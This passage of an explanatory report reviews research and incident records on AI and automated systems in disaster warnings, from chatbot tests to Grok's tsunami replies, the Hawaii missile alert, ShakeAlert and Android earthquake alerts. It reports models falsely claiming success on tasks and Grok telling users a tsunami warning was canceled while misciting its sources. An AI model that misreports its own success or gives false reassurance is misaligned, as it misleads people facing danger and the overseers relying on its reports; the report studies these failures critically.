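Access to data matters for newer models too. *AI4Fire* (2026), a study of wildfire tasks that included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared models with and without a tool for searching a fire database. None of the study's six core models answered more than 16 percent of the database questions correctly without the tool, but all six answered at least 88.5 percent correctly with it.

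Newer models don't necessarily report what they lack more accurately. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34 percent of answers when given an ordinary prompt, more than any other model. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 6 percent. With the fixed format, Claude Sonnet 5 made no such claims. A stronger model might therefore do much better in the weather replay if its developer sets it up well, but without a feed it still wouldn't have access to current warnings.

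### Damage that isn't in the picture

Models can also add details from memory that their data don't support. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, satellite and aerial images from 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. For each image, they varied only a sentence naming the place, which never mentioned a disaster.

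| Place named before the question | Intact scenes reported as damaged | Damaged scenes reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place in the image, site of a known disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Adding the date of the disaster to the place name raised false damage reports to 21.6 percent. The models also reported damage in 9.2 percent of answers about a plain gray image when given a place and date, compared with 0.8 percent without them.

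The name probably triggers an association with a disaster described in the model's training data. The effect was larger for disasters that the models had learned more about. Naming the place and date did not increase false reports when the publicly downloadable models were given images from recent disasters they didn't recognize. Internal measurements on ten of these models suggest that they still encoded what the image showed, but that the association with the known disaster pushed the answer toward "yes."

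In a hypothetical damage map of 1,000 scenes, 900 are intact and 100 are damaged. At the rates in the table, naming an obscure place produces about 23 false reports of damage and 55 true ones, so 71 percent of the reports are right. Naming a famous disaster site produces about 113 false reports and 73 true ones, so 39 percent are right. Some rescue teams would go to the famous site unnecessarily, and more of the damage at the obscure place would be overlooked.

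In simulated decisions about where to send a single rescue team, models chose the intact site over the damaged one 10.6 percentage points more often when the intact site had the famous name. Telling models to rely only on the image reduced the bias caused by the place and date from 14.5 to 3.3 points, but it also reduced detection of real damage by 21.3 points.

These images would be used by responders rather than residents trying to escape, and no human analyst took part in the simulated decisions. No one has tested whether place names distort written advice in the same way. If they do, an assistant might exaggerate the danger in a town known for a past flood and underestimate it in a town that has never been in the news.

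### When the wording changes the advice

A language model can answer the same question differently depending on whether the user types it or says it aloud. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit, 2026) tested three publicly downloadable models on 40 prompts based on real emergency alerts, giving each prompt as text and as a recording. The speakers were a pregnant woman, a mother with a toddler, a hard-of-hearing person and an older person with dementia.

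Qwen3-Omni's answers to written and spoken versions of the same questions scored 0.90 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.63 for SALMONN and 0.49 for Audio Flamingo 3. When asked in writing about a dust advisory, Audio Flamingo 3 told a person with dementia to stay indoors, close the windows and wear a mask if going out. Its answer to the spoken question left out these instructions and recommended following "safety protocols" and perhaps seeking guidance from a healthcare provider.

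The reply to another spoken question, about extreme heat, began "The speaker should follow safety protocols." This reads like a comment on a recording, so the model may have treated the speech as something to describe instead of a request for help.

The size of the gap is uncertain. One person recorded all the prompts, and the team ran no significance tests. The comparison also lacks a baseline for ordinary variation. Models often give different answers to the same written question, which may account for some of the difference between text and audio. A high similarity score can also mean that both answers are wrong in the same way.

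Written warnings are hard to score because wrong advice can sound right. *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of more than 400,000 warnings that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated for 13 kinds of crisis, using guidance from FEMA. About 100,000 are meant to be good, and the rest are deliberately flawed versions for training. Two experts reviewed 1,000 of the warnings meant to be good. They found wrong advice in 5 and made small edits to another 38.

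An error rate of 0.5 percent is low for a small 2024 model. It is also much lower than the share of official phone alerts that omit something important, though the two figures measure different faults. The test also gave the model descriptions that it could treat as accurate. At the same error rate, about 500 of the 100,000 good messages would contain wrong advice. A reviewer's chance of catching these errors during a real emergency depends on how plausible the advice sounds.

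Common automated scores are poor at finding warnings with wrong instructions because they count how many words and phrases a warning shares with a reference version. In *CrisiText*, messages with deliberately wrong instructions scored higher than messages with correct instructions and a poor tone. One of the wrong messages calmly suggests getting ready to drive away if a flood approaches, but it shares most of its words with a good warning. Dropping the "not" from "do not drive" would change the score even less.

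The team also trained models on two kinds of crisis and tested them on a third. Without official guidance in the prompt, these models described the unfamiliar hazard well but gave worse advice about what to do. An AI judge preferred the versions with guidance in 63 to 74 percent of comparisons. A fluent description of a hazard is therefore weak evidence that the advice that follows is sound.

Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *CrisiLangs*, extended the collection to Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek. They changed the emergency number from 911 to 112, because a faithful translation would have kept the American number. In every language, their trained model matched the reference warnings more closely than an untrained one did, though this comparison again measures wording more than safety.

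### From a wrong answer to an injury

Researchers can score advice directly for danger. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a test of a first-aid assistant, uses four AI judges to rate each answer from 0 to 5 and check it for twelve dangerous steps, such as removing a tourniquet. For one version of the assistant, at least one judge flagged 9 of 41 answers as unsafe, but all four agreed on only 2 of those. A similar list for disasters might include driving through floodwater or going outside during a chemical leak. People would need to check the judges' decisions, especially because the right action can depend on which road is open.

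Simulations can also test what happens after a model gives advice. In *Guide Me Out* (2026), models guide simulated civilians away from a threat. Individual messages consistently led to fewer failures than one message for everyone, and moving threats were harder to handle. But simulated civilians don't stop to call relatives or refuse to leave without a pet, as real people sometimes do. In a baseline simulation by Lim, only 42 percent of participants took the recommended action within 20 minutes of a text-style flood alert, a result that a test of the alert's wording alone would have missed.

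To estimate harm, researchers would have to combine the error rate with several numbers that no benchmark provides. Suppose 100,000 people are under a flood warning and 5 percent of them ask an assistant that has no access to the warning. At Fadurudeen's rate of 37.7 percent, about 1,900 get false reassurance. Suppose also that one in five of those stays home because of the answer, the flood arrives, and the death rates are the same as in the earlier example (200 per 100,000 for staying and 2 for leaving). The expected number of additional deaths is then about 0.75. If only one in fifty stays because of the answer, it is about 0.075.

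The replay provides only one number in this calculation, and that number comes from mostly milder alerts. Surveys could show how many people ask an assistant during a flood. Measuring how many stay home because of the answer is much harder, since some would have stayed anyway and others will hear a siren or see their neighbors leaving. An assistant might also persuade people to leave who would have ignored the official warning, and the calculation should include any lives saved that way.

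## Incident records: chatbots, AI drafts and machine translation

Incident records, such as news reports, official logs and case studies, describe errors that reached the public, whereas tests of language models count errors in answers that researchers asked for. The records can prove that a failure happens in real use, and sometimes show how, but they rarely show how often, because people seldom report correct answers.

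### A false cancellation during the July 2025 tsunami

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula at 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on July 29, 2025. Bulletins from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), the US office in Honolulu that warns Hawaii about tsunamis, show which alert was in force at each moment. *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, by the center's director, McCreery, gives the time the waves arrived.

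| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m. | The center issues a tsunami watch |
| 2:43 p.m. | The center issues a tsunami warning and expects the first wave at 7:17 p.m. |
| 3:23 p.m. | The time at which, according to Grok, the center canceled the warning. It did not |
| 3:51 p.m. | The center's next bulletin continues the warning |
| 7:10 p.m. | Waves begin to reach Hawaii |
| 10:38 p.m. | The center downgrades the warning to an advisory |
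| 8:58 a.m., July 30 | The center cancels the advisory |

Grok, a chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who tag it on the social media site X. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a reprint of a San Francisco news report, says Grok repeatedly told users that Hawaii's tsunami warning was over. One reply said the warning had been canceled at 3:23 p.m. after data showed no significant waves, and added, "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe."

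The official record contradicts this. The center issued no bulletin at 3:23, and the data did show a significant wave. A deep-ocean gauge had measured a 0.9-meter wave at 2:03 p.m., a reading that McCreery lists as the confirmation of a major tsunami. The bulletins note that such readings are generally much smaller than those on a coast. The absence of impacts at 3:23 was not evidence against a tsunami, because the first wave was still almost four hours away.

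Four minutes after the false reply, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. In Fadurudeen's replay, the assistant gave false reassurance because it had no alerts, but Grok seems to have had access to correct information and still told some users the opposite, citing its sources incorrectly. The news report doesn't explain why. A resident who asked twice might have received both answers and would have needed an official source to choose between them.

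The time in Hawaii when Grok posted the false reply is also unclear. The report dates the reply to Tuesday evening, but early evening in San Francisco is mid-afternoon in Hawaii. Someone who believed Grok at 4 p.m. had three hours to learn of the mistake, while someone who believed it at 6:45 p.m. had less than half an hour.

The evidence about Google is weaker. Users complained of errors in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google often places above its search results, but The Star doesn't reproduce any of them. One critic who called a summary "dangerously wrong" had added "+ai" to the search to make the tool produce it, so an ordinary search might not have shown it. Google replied that Search updates quickly and was now showing a dedicated alert feature to people who looked up the tsunami.

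None of these reports identifies anyone who stayed in the evacuation zone, or went back to it, because of an AI system. Civil Beat's *Hawaiʻi tsunami panic* (2026), which describes Honolulu's official review, says nobody died during the evacuation. The highest gauge reading in the state was 1.74 meters, and the tsunami did no major damage. A person who trusted Grok would therefore probably have been unharmed and had little reason to tell anyone about it.

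Official warnings also contradicted Grok. Aloha State Daily's *Tsunami warning canceled* (2025) reports that the governor held a press conference telling people to leave the coast, and that officials planned to sound sirens at 6:10 and 6:40 p.m. If people in Hawaii respond like the participants in the Chinese experiments, most of those who saw both messages would have followed the more severe one.

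However, one official source, the state emergency agency's website, was down at 3:30 p.m. It was working again by 4:28. Aloha State Daily's *Tsunami brings down HIEMA website* (2025) reports that the agency saw no sign of an attack and asked people without a safety reason to stay off the site during emergencies. In the meantime, a resident who wanted to know whether her street was in the zone had to look elsewhere, and she might have tried a chatbot.

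Many people in Hawaii also evacuated unnecessarily that day. Early findings from a state traffic study suggest that 92 percent of the vehicle traffic on Oʻahu during the jam was unnecessary. Some people near the coast could have gone to a higher floor instead of driving. The city's maps confused many residents because they showed one zone for ordinary tsunamis and a larger one for extreme tsunamis. Grok's false all-clear might have kept some unnecessary cars off the road, but it applied to people on the beach as well as those in the hills.

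In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) argues that authorities should announce the end of an emergency as deliberately as its beginning, with digitally signed messages in a consistent style. Developers could then let an assistant report a cancellation only when it has the official message.

### California's wildfire chatbot

Unlike Grok, which has no official role in a tsunami, "Ask CAL FIRE" is an official chatbot, launched by the California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (Cal Fire) in May 2025. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom promised "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). Citibot, a company that sells chatbots to local governments, built the chatbot, which draws its answers from two Cal Fire websites.

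Reporters at the news organization CalMatters tested the chatbot and published the results in July 2025 in The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | What the reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Ranch Fire contained? | 50 percent, as of June 10 | The figure was six days old, and containment had reached 85 percent |
| What should I have in my evacuation kit? | A specific list | Only this wording produced a list |
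| The same question about a "go bag," "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit" | A link to a Cal Fire site, in some cases after saying it wasn't sure | The linked site has the information |
| Which evacuation orders apply to a fire? | No information | The chatbot could not provide it |
| Who issues evacuation orders? | Sometimes law enforcement, sometimes that it didn't know | Law enforcement is correct |
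| Does Cal Fire have job openings? | None | The state's job site listed two |

CalMatters found outdated and missing answers but no invented ones. This distinction matters to engineers, who would fix old data differently from fabrication, but it matters less to users. The answer about jobs was false when the chatbot gave it, whatever the cause. The containment figure at least came with a date, so a careful reader could see that it was old. It also overstated the danger, because firefighters had since contained more of the fire. If the fire had been spreading, six-day-old data would have understated the danger.

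Issac Sanchez, a communications official at Cal Fire, agreed that people could reasonably expect the chatbot to answer questions about evacuations. Sanchez said that for a fire with no evacuation orders, it should reply that there don't appear to be any evacuations associated with the incident. This reply is safe only if the chatbot has a complete and current list of orders. Law enforcement issues those orders, so a chatbot that reads only Cal Fire's pages could miss one. It would then give false reassurance in the name of the state's fire agency, which is worse than admitting that it doesn't know. Fadurudeen's distinction between "no alert found" and "alerts not checked" applies here too.

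Before the launch, Sanchez and a team of about four people tested the chatbot with questions they expected the public to ask. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, judges them on accuracy and on whether their answers stay consistent when a question is reworded. She advises agencies to collect questions the people they serve are likely to ask, and to have members of the public try the chatbot before launch. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, recommends setting performance criteria before choosing a vendor, ideally with benchmarks from an independent party.

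The evacuation kit question shows why outsiders are useful. A newcomer who said "go bag" would have found the problem at once, but agency staff tend to share a vocabulary, so even a much larger team of them might have typed "evacuation kit" every time and missed it.

Cal Fire told CalMatters it was going through users' questions and correcting the answers, and Sanchez asked the public to "be patient." The chatbot had already improved a little by mid-June, when it could answer "What can you help me with?", a question it couldn't answer in early May. Procurement records show Cal Fire planned to host it until at least 2027, but tests from its first weeks can't be used to judge how well it works in late 2026. The Markup's published examples are all in English, so they don't show whether the answers are as good in the other languages.

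### Weather maps made with AI

An official can at least review an AI draft before the public sees it. In October 2026, Florida and Alabama declared states of emergency as Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf Coast, according to EMS1's *Hurricane Isaias approaches Gulf Coast, prompting evacuations* (2026). An Alabama county's emergency manager asked a chatbot for help drawing attention to the local risk. The resulting graphic, which the manager published, was wrong. It showed where a "sting jet," a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten the coast.

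Bittle heard this from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety center at the University of Alabama and had heard it from a meteorologist. The account doesn't name the county or describe the error. It also doesn't say how many people saw the graphic or whether any of them changed their plans.

Even so, it shows a weakness in human review. The manager presumably looked at the graphic before publishing it, but it took a meteorologist to recognize the mistake. A map that exaggerates the wind could prompt people to leave areas that are not at risk from storm surge. Surveys after Hurricane Rita linked such departures to fear of wind. A map that puts the wind in the wrong county could reassure people who should be worried.

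Weather agencies make such mistakes too. VICE's *An AI-Generated NWS Map Hallucinated Fake Towns in Idaho* describes a National Weather Service wind forecast that included nonexistent towns called "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod." The agency confirmed that it had used generative AI. Little was at stake because the forecast was for mild gusts, and the absurd names made the error easy to spot. If a map has real town names but shows the wind in the wrong place, most readers will have no reason to doubt it.

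### Translating text messages to 911

Emergency services also use AI translation to read messages from the public. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a 911 center in an Ohio city of 900,000 people that automatically translates text messages and advertises support for 55 languages. In September 2025, two of the three researchers visited the center with Arabic- and Nepali-speaking colleagues, who tried out phrases from real text messages.

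Both colleagues had trouble. In Arabic, the system handles only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in texts. In Nepali, it recognizes only the Devanagari script, but the Bhutanese-Nepali community, which includes most of the area's Nepali speakers, texts almost exclusively in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Messages in non-Latin scripts also get through only on AT&T's network, so Nepali speakers with other carriers can't use the service in Nepali at all.

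This was one informal visit, so it provides no error rates, but it shows that a system can "support" a language in a form that residents don't write.

Neither the dispatcher nor the sender can easily catch a mistranslation. The dispatcher sees the original message and the translation but usually can't read the original. The sender doesn't see the translation or which language the software detected, and nothing on the screen shows that software is translating. No human translator checks the messages, even afterward, and the supplier had given the center no evaluation data. Court and colleagues recommend showing the translation to both people, since the sender is more likely to know some English than the dispatcher is to know Nepali. They accept that the extra text might slow an emergency conversation and call for research on whether it does.

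The tool could still help some people. The center prefers voice calls and provides human interpreters for them, but interpreters took part in only about 4,000 of 670,000 calls in 2024, or 0.6 percent. About 6.4 percent of residents over five speak English less than very well. Many of them may manage in English or ask a relative to call, but others may not be calling at all. A text service that could handle the way they write might reach them. It could also do harm by drawing people away from the interpreters, and a local news report presented texting as an alternative to relying on interpreters.

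The Ohio study covers incoming messages, where an error affects one emergency at a time, whereas an error in an outgoing alert could mislead everyone who reads that language. None of the incidents described here involves a mistranslated public warning, but this is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Officials often can't read the translations they send, and many recipients can't compare them with the English, so even an instruction translated to mean its opposite could go unnoticed. Alerts can also fail as the 911 tool did, by using a formal variety of the language or a script that residents don't read easily, which a check for accuracy alone would miss.

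### Hikers who followed a chatbot's advice

The tsunami reports don't show whether anyone acted on a chatbot's answer, but hikers did in a 2026 case on Mount Shasta, in Northern California. It was not a disaster and involved no official warning. Three novice hikers used Google's Gemini to plan their route and decide what to pack. They expected to reach the summit in eight or nine hours but took about 16, then got lost in the dark and were rescued. *Rangers Warn Hikers to Stop Using AI to Plan Wilderness Trips* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the sheriff's office as saying that Gemini had advised far less food and water than they needed.

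The hikers also made mistakes, such as continuing long after noon, when climbers are supposed to turn back. It is unclear what they asked Gemini. If they told it to plan for an eight-hour climb, its packing list may have been reasonable.

Rangers on the same mountain met a woman who had camped in an area with clear "no camping" signs. She said ChatGPT had told her she could camp there. Her case resembles overtrust more closely than the rescue does, because the signs contradicted the advice she described. But people who break a rule have a motive to blame the chatbot.

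### Missing denominators

Calculating an error rate requires the total number of answers or users, which incident reports almost never include. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the share of visitors to Grand Teton National Park who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26 percent in a year. Mount Shasta's rangers average a dozen rescues a year. If 26 percent of climbers there also use AI, about three of those rescues would involve AI users even if the advice had no effect on safety.

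Total rescues don't show a clear effect either. Mount Shasta was heading for an average year. Wyoming had recorded 312 calls for search and rescue by late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in all of 2024. At that pace, it would end the year with about 385, fewer than in 2025 but slightly more than in 2024. These totals could hide a small increase or decrease caused by AI.

News outlets also favor stories that involve AI. After a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge in British Columbia, outlets across Canada and the United States reported that he had planned the trip with Anthropic's Claude. He later said he had also used Google Maps and AllTrails, a hiking app.

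Errors are easier to find when an AI system answers in public. Suppose two assistants each answer 10,000 questions during a flood warning, and each gets 2 percent wrong. One replies in public, so reporters can find all 200 errors. The other replies in private, and one in a hundred of the users who get a wrong answer posts a screenshot, so only two errors become known. The public assistant would appear a hundred times worse. Grok's public replies on X may partly explain why its tsunami errors are so well documented.

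Harmless errors go unreported, and some of the worst ones may too, because a person who dies after trusting a chatbot can't tell anyone what it said. Investigators would have to search the person's phone to find out. The number of known incidents is therefore only a minimum count of errors, and it can't be used to rank systems by safety.

The incident records lack the total number of chatbot replies, but developers could supply it for a single event. For Hawaii, xAI could count Grok's replies about the warning between 2:43 and 10:38 p.m. and calculate the share that told users the warning was over. Outside researchers could try the same count with the replies that are still public.

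## Incident records: automatic alerts and navigation apps

Alerting systems and navigation apps sent instructions to millions of people within seconds long before chatbots could. When these older systems fail, public bodies often question the operators and publish a timeline, so the records can show causes that news reports about chatbots usually can't. The FCC also requires false alerts to be reported, under rules it published in the Federal Register after a false missile alert in Hawaii.

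Few of these failures involved AI in the sense of a language model, but AI systems could fail in similar ways.

| Case | Who or what issued the instruction | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii missile alert, 2018 | An officer using menu-based software | None |
| Los Angeles evacuation warning, 2025 | County officials, through alerting software | None reported |
| ShakeAlert and Android Earthquake Alerts | Detection algorithms, with no human approval | Automatic decisions, no language model |
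| Navigation apps in the 2017 California fires | Routing algorithms | Automatic route choice, no language model |

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, includes the navigation case and cites USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017).

### The missile alert in Hawaii, 2018

On the morning of January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an alert about an incoming ballistic missile, with instructions to seek shelter immediately. There was no missile. An officer at the state's emergency management agency had sent a real alert during a drill.

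*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the FCC's early findings. A supervisor began the drill by phoning the officers on duty and playing a recording that imitated a call from the military. The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise," but it also said "this is not a drill," which wasn't part of the agency's script for drills. The officer at the alerting terminal later wrote of hearing only "this is not a drill." The officer chose a live alert from a menu that listed test and live alerts together, then clicked "yes" on a confirmation prompt that was the same for both.

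*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, the state's inquiry (Oliveira, 2018), recommended a clearer question that would name a real-world missile alert. This would help an officer who had picked the wrong line by accident. But the FCC's final report concluded that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real," according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. An officer who believed that would answer "yes" however the question was worded.

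A better safeguard would have been to require a second officer's approval. McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, told the Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that this would have prevented the alert, because only one employee had misunderstood the drill. Nobody further along could have stopped it, because phone carriers and most broadcasters relayed the alert within seconds and the system gives them no discretion to question a message.

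The agency knew about the mistake almost at once but took 38 minutes to correct it through the same channels.

| Time | Event, from the FCC's timeline |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission, which sends no message to the public |
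| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a corrective alert |
| 8:30 | The agency reaches FEMA by phone |
| 8:31 | An official starts creating the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio |

A cancellation stops equipment from repeating an alert but can't remove the message from phones that have already displayed it. People who had read the warning at 8:07 still had it on their screens after the cancellation at 8:12. The governor shared the agency's Twitter post at 8:24 and later said he couldn't do so sooner because he didn't know his password.

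It took the agency 20 minutes to start discussing a corrective alert, 4 to choose one and consult FEMA, and 14 to create and send it. Oliveira found that the agency wrongly believed it needed to consult FEMA. The call was short, but this belief may have kept staff from starting sooner. A bigger problem was the lack of preparation. In a second state review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, Hara (2018) reported that the checklist had no step for correcting a false alert or notifying the public information officer. Staff had practiced the checklist successfully 26 times, but these drills gave them no practice in retracting an alert. The agency's planners had already identified the need for an "all clear" message. Oliveira concluded that if the agency had developed one in the previous two months, the delay would not have happened.

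### What people in Hawaii did

The researchers who surveyed residents found mostly milling (seeking more information before acting), although officials described widespread panic. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) explain in *Death was not in the agenda for the day* that they recruited volunteers through social media and email, so the survey probably overstates how many residents checked social media. According to the UGA College of Public Health, 16 percent of respondents said they had seen and shared a tweet in which Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress from Hawaii, called the alert an error. Others phoned the agency, but its lines became congested and some calls didn't get through, much as the state's website failed during the 2025 tsunami.

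Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, studied 14,530 original tweets from the 38 minutes before and the 38 minutes after the correction. Before the correction, people passed the warning on, expressed fear and asked whether it was real. Afterward, some blamed the agency and asked how they could trust the next alert. Others complained that they hadn't known how to shelter from a missile, which would have been just as serious a problem if the alert had been true. The team selected tweets by search terms, so some may have come from people outside Hawaii.

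Hara wrote that the event "severely degraded" trust in the agency, but this was an official's judgment rather than a measurement. In the survey, some respondents said they no longer trusted their local government to handle emergencies. They also said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. This suggests that the loss of trust was partly specific to missile alerts. However, the wider debate about the cry-wolf effect is about what people do at the next warning, which the survey couldn't measure.

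### The Los Angeles evacuation warning, 2025

At 3:56 p.m. on January 9, 2025, two days into a series of destructive wildfires, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning for a new one, the Kenneth Fire. The county meant to reach Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills, but it acknowledged in *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025) that the message went to nearly 10 million residents and to some people in neighboring counties. The message reached places 40 miles away, according to KFI AM 640's *Faulty L.A. Fire Alerts Prompt Call for Federal Oversight* (2025).

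County staff had marked the correct area for the alert. A congressional inquiry led by Representative Robert Garcia found that the software, made by Genasys, failed to upload the area's outline to IPAWS, the federal alerting system, and did not warn the sender that the outline was missing. Without it, the alert went to the whole county (Office of Rep. Robert Garcia, *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire*, 2025).

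Genasys believes a network disruption caused the upload to fail, but this explanation is less certain than the rest. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that Genasys had traced the problem to a version of its user interface but couldn't reproduce it. Garcia's office suggested that an independent review commissioned by the county might investigate further. That review omitted the false alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One county official said the review covered only two other fires.

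The wording made the error harder for residents to catch. Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) reports that the message announced an evacuation warning "in your area" and told people to be ready to leave. The phrase "in your area" is true only if the alert reaches the right phones. If the message had named Calabasas, someone in Long Beach could have seen that it was meant for other people, even with the outline missing. The county's apology added to the confusion by calling the message an "evacuation order" in one sentence and a "warning" in the next.

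The county canceled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message after about 20 minutes, roughly half the time Hawaii took. But some phones kept receiving old alerts over the following days. The county told Congress that these "echo" alerts probably came from phone equipment that had stored messages during a power cut and sent them when the power returned. Garcia's office later blamed network overload, long alert durations and the lack of unique identifiers on messages, and rejected downed cell towers as the cause. Residents couldn't easily tell when the county had written an alert, because the messages didn't include a time. The county has since added the date and time to its templates.

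Government Technology's *Congress Members Probing L.A. County’s Faulty Emergency Alert System* describes widespread panic and confusion among people who faced no fire risk, and Garcia warned that public trust was at stake. Neither measures trust. A stronger test would compare how many people in the county left under evacuation warnings before and after January 9, or count how many switched off their alerts.

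The county stopped using Genasys to send phone alerts on January 10 and returned to it on January 30, after the company added a warning to the sender when an alert will go to the whole county. The county had reason to return, because staff had sent dozens of other phone alerts that month without such an error. Also, before they had software with ready-made zones, staff drew each area by hand, which the county called slow and prone to errors.

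### Alerts that nobody can check in time

In Hawaii, other officers were in the room, so a second approval might have taken a few seconds. An earthquake alert can't wait even that long. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, more destructive ones, and a warning system has to estimate the earthquake's location and size from the first few seconds of data.

Warning time depends on distance from the earthquake's source because the destructive waves travel at roughly 2 miles a second. If a system sends an alert 8 seconds after the earthquake begins, and phones display it immediately, a town 20 miles from the source gets about 2 seconds of warning and one 60 miles away gets about 22. Waiting another 5 seconds for better data would leave the nearer town with no warning, even though it probably faces the stronger shaking.

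At 8:06 a.m. on December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake alert system, falsely reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. People about 180 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area received phone alerts instructing them to drop, cover and hold on, according to Reuters. ShakeAlert uses nearly 1,700 of its own stations in California, Oregon and Washington, as well as data from neighboring states.

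USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to five stations near the state line. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data processing centers. The fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The software had safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient."

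Three of the five stations depended on communications that failed together, so the system had far less independent evidence than it appeared to have.

Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was the system's first "through and through" false alert. Earlier errors had involved real earthquakes for which alerts reached too many people. Reports differ on how long the USGS took to cancel the false alert. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, gives several minutes, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* gives roughly an hour. The two figures may refer to different events, such as the earthquake's removal from the agency's website and the formal cancellation.

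A false earthquake alert probably does less harm than a false evacuation order. Getting under a table takes little effort, and people can tell within a minute or two that no shaking has come. This makes *C* small in the earlier rule for when to act, so it makes sense to send an alert even when the evidence is fairly weak.

Delaying alerts to distant areas could also help prevent false alarms. Destructive waves from Carson City would take about a minute and a half to travel the 180 miles to the Bay Area, so ShakeAlert could have warned nearby towns immediately and waited another 15 or 20 seconds before alerting San Francisco. By then, a real earthquake should have shaken many more stations, and the lack of shaking there would have revealed the error. This idea is an inference from wave speeds, not a USGS proposal, and the delay would give distant residents less warning of a real earthquake.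 The USGS says it is changing how the software recognizes false triggers but must keep alerts extremely fast.

### Android phones and the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey

Many countries can't afford a dense network of seismic stations, so Google uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes. Its software looks for an earthquake that would explain the shaking recorded by many phones. One of the developers told Physics World that when the match is good enough, the software declares an earthquake and estimates its size, location and starting time. The feature is on by default on most Android phones.

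*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries. Figures published by Android Authority show how much warning people got. In a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in April 2025, the first alert went out after 8 seconds, and people who felt moderate to strong shaking had a few seconds to 20 seconds of warning. In a magnitude 5.7 earthquake in Nepal in November 2023, the first alert took 15.6 seconds, but people had 10 to 60 seconds of warning.

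The system performed much worse in February 2023, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.7 struck Turkey and killed more than 55,000 people. It detected them but badly underestimated their size. Google's most urgent alert sounds even when a phone is set to "do not disturb." Google found that the system should have sent about 10 million of these alerts but sent 469, according to techyes' *Google’s Android early warning system severely underestimated Turkey’s lethal earthquakes*, which summarizes the *Science* paper. Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) also reports the underestimate.

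Many more people received some kind of alert. TechSpot's *Google is using two billion Android phones to detect earthquakes worldwide* puts the total at 4.5 million, so nearly all of these alerts must have been milder. This mattered because the first earthquake struck before dawn, when a quiet notification would have left most people asleep. A mild alert could also mislead people who were awake into expecting light shaking.

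Google's paper acknowledges "several limitations" in the algorithm. Very large earthquakes are also difficult for any early warning system, because the fault can keep breaking for a minute or more and the first few seconds may not show how big the earthquake will become. Nobody knows how many lives the missing alerts could have saved. A few seconds of warning might be enough to get away from a window but would seldom be enough to get out of a collapsing apartment block.

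A count of wholly false alerts would leave out Google's failure in Turkey in 2023, which affected people in two of the deadliest earthquakes of recent decades. By that measure, ShakeAlert's mistake in December 2025 would look worse than Google's.

### Why an app sends drivers toward a fire

A navigation app can give a dangerous instruction even when its traffic data are correct. Apps such as Waze rely heavily on information from other drivers and route people from slow roads onto quieter ones. During a wildfire, a road may be quiet because its residents have fled or the police have closed it.

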